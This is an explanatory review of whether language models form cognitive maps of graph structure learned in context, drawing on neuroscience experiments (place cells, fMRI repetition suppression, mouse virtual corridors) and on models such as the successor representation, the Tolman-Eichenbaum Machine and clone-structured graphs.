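# Cognitive maps in language models: can interpretability methods recover structure learned in context?

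## What is a cognitive map, and where could one be found in a language model?

A cognitive map is an internal representation of how things are related, which lets an animal or person make inferences beyond what they have directly experienced. The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the idea in 1948 to explain how rats find their way through mazes, and neuroscientists later linked it to particular brain cells. More recently, researchers have looked for similar representations in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next.

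Suppose a reader sees the words "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera" and then hundreds more, all from the same set of sixteen. The order seems arbitrary. In fact someone has laid the words out on a grid and is moving from square to neighbouring square, writing down each word on arrival. The reader never sees the grid, which looks like this:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | house | box | rock |
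| bird | milk | sand | math |
| car | plane | sun | code |
| egg | opera | mango | phone |

The example comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, who gave such sequences to a language model and reported that its internal states came to resemble the grid. A patient human could work out the layout from the same words, and would then know things that the text never shows directly, such as that "apple" and "phone" lie in opposite corners, six steps apart. Does a language model build anything comparable? Could a person who had never seen the grid extract it from the model's internal states, and know that the extraction was right? Park and colleagues drew the grid themselves, so they knew what to look for, but when a model picks up structure from an ordinary document, there is no known answer to check against.

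### From mazes to brain cells

Early twentieth-century psychologists mostly explained maze learning by stimulus and response. In their account, the animal associates particular places in the maze with particular movements, and reward strengthens the association. *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* (2022) describes two observations that Tolman thought this account could not explain. First, rats that explored a maze while fully fed and unrewarded still learned routes through it. Psychologists call this latent learning because the animal's behavior doesn't show the knowledge until it has a reason to take an efficient route. Second, rats took shortcuts, which a chain of learned associations does not predict. Tolman concluded that the rat must have something like a "field map of the environment".

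Scholars disagree about how much Tolman meant by this. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that readers distort the 1948 article when they treat it as early cognitive psychology. The evidence from animals is also disputed. In a 1996 review, Andrew Bennett pointed out that an animal taking an apparently new shortcut may have taken it before, may be keeping track of its own movements, or may be heading for a familiar landmark that it recognises from a new angle. Any of these would explain the behaviour without a map in Tolman's sense. Critics of the language-model experiments have since made a similar objection.

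Recordings from single neurons gave the idea a physical basis. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells in the rat hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. Each place cell fires mainly when the rat is in one region of its surroundings, so an observer who knows each cell's region can tell roughly where the rat is from which cells are firing. Neighbouring place cells don't necessarily correspond to neighbouring regions, so the layout of the room can be found in the pattern of firing across many cells but not in the anatomy.

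In 2005, researchers discovered grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, the main source of input to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many regularly spaced locations, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. The Nobel Assembly (2014) gave that year's prize in physiology or medicine to O'Keefe and to May-Britt and Edvard Moser for discovering place cells and grid cells.

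In 1978, between the two discoveries, O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel published *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*, which turned Tolman's loose idea into a theory of what the hippocampus does. They took "map" far more literally than he had, arguing that the structure is spatial, innate and common to all animals with cognition. They proposed that in humans the same system also handles language, with the left hippocampus mapping meanings and the right one still mapping space.

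Theorists still disagree about whether memory for non-spatial things is map-like. *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* notes that some hippocampal cells encode when something happened, which some take to extend the theory and others take to count against it. Work on language models uses "cognitive map" in the broad sense, which allows relations of any kind. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) use a family as their example. A person who is told that Alice's daughter is Beth and that Beth's daughter is Carol concludes that Alice is Carol's grandmother. The person does this by combining the general shape of a family tree, which they already know, with three names they were just given.

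### Graphs, walks and what stays hidden

Mathematicians describe a set of relations as a graph, which is a collection of nodes with edges linking some pairs of them. The word grid has 16 nodes, one for each word, and 24 edges, one for each pair of horizontal or vertical neighbours. The graph depends only on which pairs are linked, so rotating, mirroring or crumpling a drawing of the grid does not change it.

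A random walk turns a graph into a sequence. It starts at some node and at each step moves to a neighbour of the current node, with each neighbour equally likely. After "apple", which is in a corner, the next word is "bird" or "house" with probability 1/2 each. After "milk", it is "bird", "house", "plane" or "sand" with probability 1/4 each. The graph is the latent structure of the resulting text, meaning the relations that generate the sequence but are not explicit in it.

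What a learner has to work out depends on how much the words reveal about the graph. In the grid example, every node has its own visible name, so the learner only has to find the links, which is fairly easy. Each of the 24 edges can be crossed in either direction, which makes 48 possible pairs of consecutive words. The longest walks that Park and colleagues used run to about 1,400 words, so each pair appears about 29 times on average. A learner could recover the complete graph just by listing these pairs, without working out its overall shape.

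The problem gets harder when the nodes are hidden. Suppose "door" replaces both "milk" and "code" in the same grid. A clerk who lists pairs now finds that "door" has seven neighbours, because the list treats two nodes as one. To recover the real grid, a learner has to notice that a "door" reached from "bird" leads to different words than a "door" reached from "phone", and conclude that there are two doors. "Door" is an aliased observation, meaning that two or more hidden states produce it. Several words can also stand for one node. In one task from *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), the random walk runs over hidden parent nodes, and the model receives only a word picked at random from those belonging to the current parent. The learner has to discover which words belong together before it can work out how the nodes are linked.

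### What a transformer does with a prompt

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each of the sixteen grid words is a single token. The transformer assigns each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and then updates these vectors through a series of layers. Park and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available Meta model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer.

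A layer adds its results to the existing vector and does not overwrite it. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. With $h_t^{\ell}$ for the activation at position $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$, the update is

$$h_t^{\ell+1} = h_t^{\ell} + a_t^{\ell} + m_t^{\ell},$$

where $a_t^{\ell}$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $m_t^{\ell}$ that of a small network that works on each position separately.

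Only the attention heads move information from one position to another. A head computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds content, from each activation. It also computes a query from the current activation. The better the query matches an earlier position's key, the more of that position's value the head adds to the current residual stream. Information flows only from earlier words to later ones. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each layer. Some do simple jobs, such as copying information from the previous token.

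After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the walk has just reached "milk", a model that has learned the grid should put nearly all its probability on "bird", "house", "plane" and "sand".

None of this changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed and that determine how each layer behaves. Yet the predictions improve as the walk goes on. This adaptation to the prompt without any change in the weights is called in-context learning. Park and colleagues arranged the words at random, so the weights cannot already contain the arrangement. Anything the model has learned about it, including any map, must be in what the model computes while reading. Qin and colleagues similarly point out that information in the prompt about their family trees can affect the answer only through the activations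 at those earlier tokens and the keys and values computed from them.

Some papers use "cognitive map" for a map that the model writes out as text. In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the map is a decision tree that the model learns to write out before it plans a route. *MindCube* (2025) uses the term for a layout of objects in JSON, a structured text format, and states that it does not try to copy the neurological basis of the original concept. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) includes a task in which models turn a written navigation log into a grid or a JSON map. A written map does not establish whether anything in the model's activations matches it, and the experiments on hidden graphs study the activations.

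### Drawing a picture of the activations

A vector with 4,096 entries is impossible to plot directly, and a word may occur dozens of times in the prompt with a slightly different activation each time. Researchers usually start with the word average, which is the mean of a word's activations at one layer over many of its occurrences. For the grid, this gives sixteen vectors, $\bar{h}_w$, one for each word $w$.

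Principal component analysis (PCA) then looks for the flat plane on which these sixteen points spread out the most. If $\bar{h}$ is the mean of all sixteen, the first principal component is the direction $u_1$, a vector of length one, that maximises

$$\sum_{w} \left(u_1 \cdot (\bar{h}_w - \bar{h})\right)^2.$$

The second component, $u_2$, maximises the same sum among all directions perpendicular to $u_1$. A word's coordinates in the plot are its positions along these two directions. When Park and colleagues made this plot for a long prompt, the sixteen points formed a somewhat irregular version of the grid.

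The procedure never receives the list of edges, so a grid in the plot reflects something about the activations. But sixteen points can spread over as many as fifteen dimensions, and the plot shows only two. Words that look close together in the plot may be far apart in the full space, and a structure that lies along the third and fourth components will not appear. The person reading the plot also tends to know the true graph already. Lines between neighbouring words make a grid easy to see, but drawing them requires already knowing the grid. Park and colleagues acknowledge that PCA plots have known pitfalls and support theirs with a numerical measure, though that measure also requires the true graph.

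Researchers in this field also often use probes and interventions. A probe is a simple model trained on labelled activations to predict a property the researcher has chosen, such as a word's row in the grid. An intervention changes the language model's internal state, for instance by replacing an activation with one from a different prompt, to see how the output changes. Since a probe can only find what its designer thought to label, researchers are also interested in methods that work without labels, such as sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions from the activations.

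### Decoded, inferred, used

Tolman used behaviour to argue for a map that he could not observe. With language models, researchers often start with a picture of the activations and then argue about what it means. Saying that a model "has" a map of the grid can mean at least three different things.

One claim is that the structure can be decoded, meaning that some method applied to the activations recovers the grid or something close to it. This is a modest claim on its own, because the prompt contains every link many times. If the activations merely keep a trace of each word and the word before it, a good enough decoder can rebuild the whole graph from them. An observer may then credit the model with a graph that the decoder assembled.

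The claim that the model inferred the structure is stronger. It means that the model computed relations that go beyond the pairs in the text. The weaker claim can be true without this one. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that attention heads that blend each word with its predecessor may produce a grid-shaped picture as a by-product, because the predecessor in a random walk is always a neighbour. Evidence for inference has to come from cases where copying pairs is not enough, such as a link that the walk never crossed, or the two doors.

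The final claim is that the model uses the structure when it produces an answer. Good predictions do not establish this, because a model could continue the walk by recalling earlier pairs, without using an accurate grid encoded in its activations. The title of *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) refers to this possibility. An inert representation is one that can be decoded but has no effect on the answer in the context tested. The direct way to check for one is to intervene on the encoded grid, leaving everything else unchanged, and see whether the answers change accordingly.

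## How did neuroscientists show that brains infer hidden structure?

Neuroscientists showed people sequences drawn from hidden graphs years before anyone tried this with a language model. They too had to distinguish inference from a record of which things appeared close together, and later experiments made it progressively harder to explain the brain's map as such a record.

### A walk that nobody noticed

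Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017), in *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, built a graph of twelve nodes and assigned a picture of an object to each. They shuffled the pictures separately for each of 23 volunteers, so objects that looked alike were no more likely than others to be neighbours.

On the first day, each volunteer watched a random walk on this graph in which an object could return only after at least three others had appeared. They saw 133 pictures in each of twelve blocks, about 1,600 in all. The instructions didn't mention a sequence or any structure. Each picture appeared either the normal way round or as its mirror image, and the volunteers pressed the button for that orientation. This kept them looking at the objects but gave them no reason to care about the order. When the researchers questioned them after the whole experiment,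 none had noticed any structure.

The next day, the volunteers were scanned while they viewed seven of the twelve objects in random order, with each object following each of the others 30 times. Using fewer objects allowed more repetitions of each pair, which made the measurement more reliable. The volunteers' task also changed, and they now had to report occasionally whether the last picture had a small grey patch. Since the order no longer followed the graph, any sign of the graph in their brain activity had to come from the day before.

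### Measuring similarity with repetition suppression

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Its smallest unit, the voxel, is a few millimetres across and combines the activity of many neurons, so fMRI can't directly show whether two objects activate the same cells. Garvert and colleagues used an indirect method called repetition suppression, or fMRI adaptation. A population of neurons responds less strongly when it has just responded to something similar. If a teapot and a shoe activate overlapping sets of neurons, the response to the shoe will be weaker right after the teapot than after an object that activates different neurons. A weaker response to the second object is therefore a sign that the brain represents the two objects similarly.

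If a brain region contains a map of the graph, its response to an object should grow with the number of links between that object and the one before it. The seven objects were one, two or three links apart. Garvert and colleagues found the predicted increase in the entorhinal cortex on both sides of the brain. They then checked a single location identified by an earlier study of spatial navigation, so they could not have picked it to suit their own data. Activity there also varied with distance. It was lower at one and two links than at three, but the difference between one and two was not reliable (p = 0.11).

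### Which kinds of co-occurrence the comparisons exclude

Neighbours on the graph had appeared one after the other during training, so a weak response to an object after its neighbour might show only that the brain had stored the pair. Objects two or three links apart had never appeared consecutively, so a memory of consecutive pairs alone would not predict different responses at those two distances. But in a part of the entorhinal cortex that the researchers selected using a separate comparison, the response was lower for objects two links apart than for objects three links apart (p = 0.03, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time).

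Objects a few links apart also tend to appear close together in time. Garvert and colleagues put both the number of links and time into one regression, measuring time as the average number of objects that came between each pair during training. The number of links predicted the brain response (p = 0.003), but the time measure did not (p = 0.22). By chance, each volunteer had also crossed some links more often in one direction than in the other. The brain response followed the average of the two directions, which counts against the idea that the brain simply recorded which object came next.

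None of this rules out a subtler kind of co-occurrence. The brain could keep a running tally of what tends to appear soon after each object, giving less weight to later arrivals. Objects two links apart would then score higher than objects three links apart, and if associations work in both directions, the tally would also be symmetrical. Garvert and colleagues' results fit this kind of account. Entorhinal activity followed a measure called communicability, which adds up all the routes between two objects and gives longer routes less weight. A separate group of 26 people did the button-pressing task on both days. They responded more slowly when an object was less strongly connected to the preceding one by this measure, and the number of links between the two had no additional effect.

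The paper takes this as evidence for a predictive map, one of several formal accounts of how brains could encode relations. The representation is a map in a useful sense, since it relates objects that never appeared together. But a simple learning rule could build it from the visible pictures alone.

### Carrying a known layout over to new pictures

Evidence of inference would be clearer if people filled in a link they had never seen because they recognised the type of graph. *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models* (Mark, Moran and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two types of graph. One was a hexagonal lattice of 36 pictures that wrapped around at the edges, so it had no border. The other had 35 pictures in five tight clusters, with a few links between clusters. Every picture in both graphs had exactly six neighbours, so people could not tell the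 graphs apart by the number of neighbours.

Sixty students took part in the first experiment. On day one, half of them learned two hexagonal graphs and half learned two clustered graphs, each with its own pictures. On day two, everyone learned a hexagonal graph with new pictures, but the researchers never showed them some of its links. This time the students saw isolated pairs of neighbours instead of a continuous walk, because a link that is always missing from a walk might look like an obstacle.

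Participants then judged which of two pictures was closer to a target. The two were equally far away according to the links participants had seen, but one was closer if a withheld link existed. Participants who had learned hexagonal graphs the day before answered 54% of these questions correctly, against 50%, the chance level, for the others (p = 0.016). This small difference came from a few participants who were extremely reliable, while many of the rest gained nothing measurable from the previous day.

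Mark and colleagues simulated several learners to check whether a learner could fill in gaps without recognising the layout. One that stored only associations between the pictures did worse than chance on the withheld links. Another smoothed over the fine detail of its associations and did better than chance, with no earlier experience of any lattice. So filling in a gap is weak evidence on its own that a learner has recognised the layout. But smoothing works on one graph at a time and would give the same answers whatever the person had done the day before, so it cannot explain why the two groups of students differed.

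In a second experiment, 40 other participants learned a clustered graph on day two and had to navigate from one picture to another. Those who had seen clustered graphs before needed fewer steps. They also preferred pictures that led from one cluster to the next, even when doing so took them further from the target. Mark and colleagues acknowledge that these people may have carried over a habit that suits clustered graphs rather than knowledge of the layout itself.

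### Looking for the shared layout in the brain

Behaviour alone doesn't show what the brain keeps from one graph to the next. Repetition suppression is little help, because it would require knowing which picture in the new graph corresponds to which in the old one, and a 36-node lattice and a 42-node lattice have no such correspondence.

Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex*, compared the way voxels vary together. For a group of neighbouring voxels, they used principal component analysis to find the patterns of joint activity that account for most of the variation while a person views graph 1. They then measured how much of the variation on graph 2 the same patterns account for:

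$$V_{12} = \mathrm{diag}\left(P_1^{\top} A_2 A_2^{\top} P_1\right).$$

Here the columns of $P_1$ are the patterns from graph 1, in order of importance, and $A_2$ holds the activity of each voxel for each short sequence of pictures from graph 2. Each entry of $V_{12}$ measures how much the activity on graph 2 varies along one of these patterns. If the leading patterns from graph 1 also capture most of the variation on graph 2, activity in the same groups of voxels rises and falls together on both graphs, regardless of which pictures are shown.

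The analysis covered 28 people, who had each spent four days learning two hexagonal graphs, of 36 and 42 pictures, and two clustered graphs of similar sizes. The researchers had trained two people for each scanning slot and scanned the better performer, so the sample is not typical of people in general. In the right entorhinal cortex, activity patterns from hexagonal graphs fitted the activity on hexagonal graphs better than patterns from clustered graphs did. The effect also appeared in a region that Baram, Muller and colleagues (2021) had identified with a different task in *Entorhinal and ventromedial prefrontal cortices abstract and generalize the structure*.

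This is weaker evidence of transfer than it may look. The comparison combines tests between the two hexagonal graphs with tests of each graph against itself in another part of the scan, where the pictures and even the short sequences were the same. Everyone learned the hexagonal graphs on the first two days and the clustered ones on the next two, so differences between the two types could also reflect when they were learned. The clustered graphs showed no clear effect in the entorhinal cortex, although 26 of the 28 people could say that the pictures in those graphs came in groups. Mark and colleagues suggest that their method may not work well for clustered graphs, because a code that only distinguishes the pictures linking the clusters from the rest would hardly vary during the scan.

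Where the brain holds such a map may also depend on how long ago it was learned. Garvert and colleagues found no clear map outside the hippocampal region a day after training. Baram, Nili and colleagues (2026), in *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, report a map at the front of the brain that emerges with consolidation, the process that stabilizes memories over time.

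### Corridors that look the same

In all of these experiments, every node had its own picture, but in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) gave mice a problem in which different places looked identical. Eleven mice each ran on a floating ball with their heads held still, while screens showed a virtual corridor 230 cm long. In one version of the corridor, water was available at a reward zone 130 cm along, and in the other at a zone 180 cm along. Both versions had the same grey walls and the same markings at the two zones. The only visible difference was a 40 cm patterned stretch near the start, so after passing it, the mouse had to remember the pattern to know which version it was in.

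At first the mice licked for water everywhere. They then learned to lick only around the two reward zones, later to stop once they had received water, and finally to lick only near the correct zone. Throughout learning, Sun and colleagues used a microscope to image the hippocampus through a glass window in the skull. The neurons there contained a protein that glows when they are active. The researchers tracked an average of about 4,000 neurons per mouse from day to day.

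They averaged each neuron's activity over every 5 cm of corridor, which gave one vector per location, and then correlated the vectors from the two versions. A correlation of 1 means the activity is the same, and a correlation near 0 means it is unrelated. In the first session, most mice had moderately similar activity in all the grey stretches. By the third session, activity in different grey stretches of the same corridor had become largely distinct. After that, activity generally came to differ between the two versions, first in the stretch before the far zone and then in the stretch before the near zone. One likely reason for this order is that a mouse approaching the far zone has either just had water or not, whereas before the near zone it has only its memory of the pattern to distinguish the versions. Mice varied, and some had well-separated activity from the start.

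In most mice, neural activity at the beginning and end of the corridor stayed similar across versions, even after full training. At those points, the version doesn't affect what the mouse will meet next, because the mouse learns which version comes next only when a new pattern appears.

Bingman (2025) points out in *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning* that evidence has accumulated since the 1990s that place cells respond to much more than position. Sun and colleagues add to this evidence by recording how thousands of these responses change as an animal learns a task.

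### Why look-alike places are a harder test

When each node has its own picture, a brain can represent the nodes by their pictures and let the representations of pictures that often appear close together become similar. That is enough to produce distances like those Garvert and colleagues measured. The same mechanism fails in the corridors because it would have a single representation of grey wall, linked to everything that borders grey wall, like the clerk's single "door" in the word grid. When Sun and colleagues plotted one mouse's activity early in training, it had roughly this form, with a hub for all the grey stretches and spokes to each of the other sights.

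To do better, the animal has to distinguish places that look the same, using something it can no longer see. Learning which sights occur together makes this harder, because it gives every grey stretch the same associations. Blending each moment with the previous one isn't enough either, because the grey stretch between the pattern and the near zone is 30 cm long, and for most of it the previous moment was also grey.

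Two findings make it unlikely that a passive, lingering trace of the pattern, rather than inference, explains why activity differed between the two versions. In most mice, the difference grew over several sessions, although the pattern was visible from the first session. Activity was also similar at the end of the corridor, even though the mouse had recently drunk at a different place in each version, and a passive trace would have preserved that difference. The mice seem to have kept the differences that mattered for what came next and dropped the others.

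Sun and colleagues also lengthened the grey stretch before the near zone for three trained mice. If the pattern had indicated water at the near zone, neurons that normally fired just before that zone kept firing for the whole extra distance. If the pattern had indicated water at the far zone, activity shifted early to the state that normally came just before the far zone, then jumped back when the near zone's markings appeared. The distance run and the view of the wall were the same in both cases, so neither explains the difference. When the patterns were replaced with new ones, activity elsewhere in the corridor stayed largely the same, and the mice learned each new pair in about 147 trials, compared with 483 for the original pair.

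Expert mice lick at different places in the two versions, so some of the difference in activity may reflect movement or the expectation of water. Sun and colleagues also did not alter the hippocampal activity to test whether licking changed, so they did not establish that the mice rely on the separated code. Good performance does not require a separated code in principle, since a small transformer that they trained on the same sequences predicted them accurately without separating the look-alike stretches.

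### What the experimenters knew when they looked

All of these researchers already knew the structure they were looking for. Garvert and colleagues had drawn the graph themselves, and their main analysis searched for brain activity that rises with distance on it. They also plotted the objects without supplying the graph's links. They used multidimensional scaling to place the objects on a plane so that the distances between them matched, as closely as possible, the strength of the brain's response to each object after each of the others. Distances in the plot correlated with distances on the true graph at 0.65, and only 0.28% of the alternative graphs with seven links correlated as strongly.

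This recovery relied on knowledge of the graph in two places, as well as on brain data. First, the table was an average across all the volunteers. The objects were at different nodes for each volunteer, so lining up their data required knowing which node each object occupied. Second, calculating the score of 0.65 required knowing the graph in advance, as did drawing the lines on the plot of the word grid.

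In their behavioural experiments, Mark and colleagues knew which links they had withheld and based their questions on those links. The analysis in their scanner study used much less information. It took into account only the type of graph a person was viewing, and did not match individual pictures across graphs. It could show that brain responses to two graphs had something in common, but not what either graph looked like.

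Sun and colleagues used the mouse's position and the version of the corridor to compute their correlations. They also plotted the neural activity with a method that used neither. In a well-trained mouse, the points formed a ring that splits into two strands and rejoins, as the two versions of the corridor do. But the researchers chose the viewing angles that best showed the changes during learning, and they already knew how the corridors were laid out when they interpreted the shape.

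## What forms could such a map take inside a network?

Neuroscientists have built several mathematical models of how a brain could encode a graph, and these suggest what to look for when searching a network's activations for a map. Each model stores different information, so each would leave a different pattern in the activations.

### Storing where a walk is likely to go

A network could represent each place by the places that tend to come after it. Places that lead to the same destinations would then get similar representations, however different they look. Dayan (1993) introduced this idea as the successor representation in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. It comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns to act from rewards.

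Let $T$ be the matrix whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that a step from node $i$ goes to node $j$. The entries of $T^n$ are then the probabilities for $n$ steps ahead. The successor representation adds up all of these, with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step into the future:

$$M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma T)^{-1}.$$

$M_{ij}$ is the expected number of visits to $j$ on a walk from $i$, with later visits counting for less. The identity matrix $I$ counts the starting position as a visit.

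Take four words arranged in a ring, a walk that moves to either neighbour with probability 1/2, and $\gamma = 0.5$. By symmetry, $M$ has only three different entries: $s$ for the node itself, $n$ for each neighbour and $o$ for the opposite node. Each equals half the average entry one step later, plus 1 if the walk is already at the target:

$$s = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}n, \qquad n = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{s+o}{2}, \qquad o = \tfrac{1}{2}n.$$

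The solution is $s = 7/6$, $n = 1/3$ and $o = 1/6$. The entry for opposite words, $o$, is above zero even though they never appear consecutively, because the walk can get from one to the other in two steps. If the four rows of $M$ were activation vectors, PCA would place them at the corners of a square, with neighbouring words at adjacent corners. A network that stored only what tends to come next could therefore produce a picture of the ring.

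Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, proposed that the hippocampus encodes something like $M$. They pointed out that place cells respond to rewards and to the animal's habits of movement, which a purely geometric map would not predict. Whittington, McCaffary and colleagues (2022), in *How to build a cognitive map*, review how the rows of $M$ resemble the firing of place cells, and how its eigenvectors, the patterns that multiplying by $M$ only rescales, resemble that of grid cells. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* notes that the theory also accounts for Tolman's latent learning. If $r$ lists the reward at each place, then $v = Mr$ gives the value of every starting point. A rat that has explored a maze without food already has $M$, so once it finds food, it only has to fill in $r$.

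The drawback is that $M$ depends on how the animal usually moves. Cutting one link in the ring lowers the entry between the two words it joined from 1/3 to 2/45 and changes all the other entries too. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes this as a tradeoff of caching: stored answers are quick to look up but accurate only for certain questions. The dependence on movement can also be used as a test. If the walk goes clockwise more often than anticlockwise, the graph stays the same but $M$ changes, so a predictive map should change and a plain record of links should not. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* provides some evidence of this kind. It reports that a successor representation that includes rodents' movement biases fits firing in the subiculum, the main output of the hippocampus, better than a purely spatial model does.

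### Separating positions from what is found there

The successor representation of one set of words does not help with another set, even if both are arranged on the same kind of grid. In *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020) designed a neural network that can reuse the layout with new objects. They trained it on many worlds that share a structure but contain different objects. At each step, the network receives the current object and the action taken, such as "north" or "parent", and must predict the next object.

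The network keeps a position code, $g$, separate from the code for the object, $x$. An action $a$ updates the position through a matrix $W_a$, which the network learns during training:

$$g_{t+1} = \sigma(g_t W_a),$$

where $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. Neuroscientists call this kind of updating path integration. Training has to make every position's code distinct, while also ensuring that different routes to the same position produce the same code. On a grid, north, east, south and west must cancel out. In a family, "uncle" must have the same effect as "father" followed by "brother", and a different effect from "brother" followed by "father".

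The network records which object is at which position by storing the product of every element of $x$ with every element of $g$. It predicts the next object by computing the next position and retrieving the memory that matches that position. It can also use an object to retrieve the positions where that object has appeared, which helps correct errors that build up in $g$.

A network that has already learned how grids work can predict links it has never crossed. If it walks through the word grid from "apple" east to "house", south to "milk" and west to "bird", it can predict that going north leads to "apple". In an example from Whittington and colleagues, an 18-step walk visits every node of a graph, which is enough to infer all 42 of its links. After learning about many families, the trained network also answered questions about new ones. When told that Bob is the brother of Cat, who is Fran's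 mother, it named Fran as Bob's niece.

A position should therefore have the same code in two worlds, even if different words occupy it. One test is to train a probe to read row and column from one prompt, then apply it to another prompt with the words shuffled. The probe should still work if the model has a shared position code, but not if the model represents each word only as a list of the other words likely to follow it.

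The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine receives the direction of each move as input, whereas a language model reading the word grid can learn from "apple bird" only that the two words are neighbours. To use a position code, the language model would first have to work out what counts as a direction.

### The connection to transformers

Retrieving a memory by position is close to what an attention head does. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, derived the connection by considering a single retrieval step without its non-linear function. If certain weightings are constant, as they probably become in training, the object the network retrieves is

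$$\hat{x}_t \propto \sum_{\tau < t} (g_t \cdot g_\tau)\, x_\tau.$$

Each earlier object counts in proportion to how well its position matches the current one. An attention head computes the same kind of sum, with $g_t$ as the query, $g_\tau$ as the keys and $x_\tau$ as the values. The main difference is that a transformer first applies a softmax, which turns the matching scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

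Whittington, Warren and Behrens then built a transformer along these lines. Its queries and keys depended only on position, and its values depended only on objects. Actions updated the position codes. After training, some of these codes resembled grid cells. The researchers stress that their argument is based on the mathematical relationship between transformers and models of the hippocampus, not on this resemblance.

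An ordinary language model does not have position codes of this kind. Its position encodings record where a token is in the text, so two visits to "milk" 300 words apart have very different positions, even though they are at the same place on the grid. The model would have to compute its place on the grid from the words themselves. *MapFormer* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2026) changes the encodings to make this easier. A common method, rotary encoding, rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows steadily along the text. In MapFormer, the model learns how far each token should rotate them, so "north" and "south" can cancel out and the name of an object can leave the position unchanged. Because the angles add up, the order of the moves does not matter. That suits a grid, where north then east leads to the same place as east then north, but not a family tree, where the order of steps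 matters.

### Giving one observation several hidden states

Suppose a learner sees only the sequences A-X-B and C-X-D, equally often. If it has one state for X, it predicts B or D with probability 1/2 each, whatever came before X. It would also expect A-X-D in a quarter of all sequences, although that sequence never occurs. Two copies of X solve this problem, because A can lead to X₁ and then B, while C leads to X₂ and then D. Both copies stand for the same visible item, but the active one determines which item comes next.

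George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021), in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, built a model of the hippocampus on this idea. Each observation $x$ has a fixed supply of hidden copies, or clones, $C(x)$. Leaving out actions, the probability of a sequence is the sum over every way of assigning clones to it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \sum_{z_1 \in C(x_1)} \cdots \sum_{z_N \in C(x_N)} P(z_1)\prod_{n=1}^{N-1} P(z_{n+1}\mid z_n).$$

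The model starts with no assignment of clones to places. Training alternates between estimating which clones were probably active and using these estimates to update the transition probabilities. The learned transition probabilities form a graph that a person can draw.

George and colleagues tested this on a room with 48 locations but only four colours. The model recovered the room's layout, with a few redundant nodes, from a random walk of 50,000 steps that included the actions. It also recovered the layout of a room of the same size in which only the areas near the walls looked distinctive, but in a larger room of 9 by 11 locations it confused a few places in the middle. Without the actions, it recovered only part of the layout. The model also learned from separate walks through two overlapping rooms and joined them into a single map.

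If a language model worked this way, its activations for an aliased word would form separate groups, one for each hidden state. Averaging the activations over all of the word's occurrences would merge the groups for the two doors, so an observer would have to examine individual occurrences, as Sun and colleagues did with stretches of grey corridor.

Clones determine which states exist, and a network could then compute a successor representation over those states or attach a position code to each. In the A-X-B example, a successor representation over visible items would give X a single row that mixes B and D, while one over clones would give X₁ and X₂ separate rows. A tidy plot of an unaliased graph would not distinguish these possibilities.

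### Transformers trained on nothing but grids

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find out which kind of solution emerges. The models used GPT-2 small, an older design with 12 layers and 124 million weights, and trained on 4-by-4 grids whose nodes had new two-letter names each time. One model learned to continue random walks that included the direction of each move. Another received a path that visited all 16 nodes exactly once and learned to write out the shortest route between two of them. Each model trained on a million examples.

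In the random-walk model, linear probes recovered a node's coordinates increasingly well up to layer 8, where they explained about 93% of the variation. Baumgartner and colleagues then set the activations of all earlier direction words to zero at a chosen layer and had the model complete loops of 4 to 12 moves. Accuracy was close to zero when they did this in the early layers and 100% when they did it at layer 8 or later. By that point the model had evidently moved the necessary information from the direction words to other tokens. In the shortest-path model, accuracy recovered gradually as the intervention moved to later layers, and it depended on the direction words through all 12 layers.

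The two models also behaved differently on new grids. The random-walk model predicted valid next steps on 5-by-5 grids with 98.3% accuracy. The shortest-path model made no errors on the kind of problem it had trained on but found only 3.6% of routes from one edge of a 5-by-5 grid to the other. Further training with random walks as context improved its generalisation, but the model still relied on the direction words in the same way.

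Rambaud and colleagues argue that transformers with fixed position encodings cannot, in principle, solve problems that depend on this kind of structure. That claim seems to need qualifying, since the random-walk model has ordinary encodings. But Baumgartner and colleagues did not change the encoded coordinates to see whether the predicted moves changed to match. Deleting the direction words shows when the model stops relying on them, but not that it uses the coordinates instead. The original two models also differed in both their data and their task, so comparing them does not show which of these led to the different methods.

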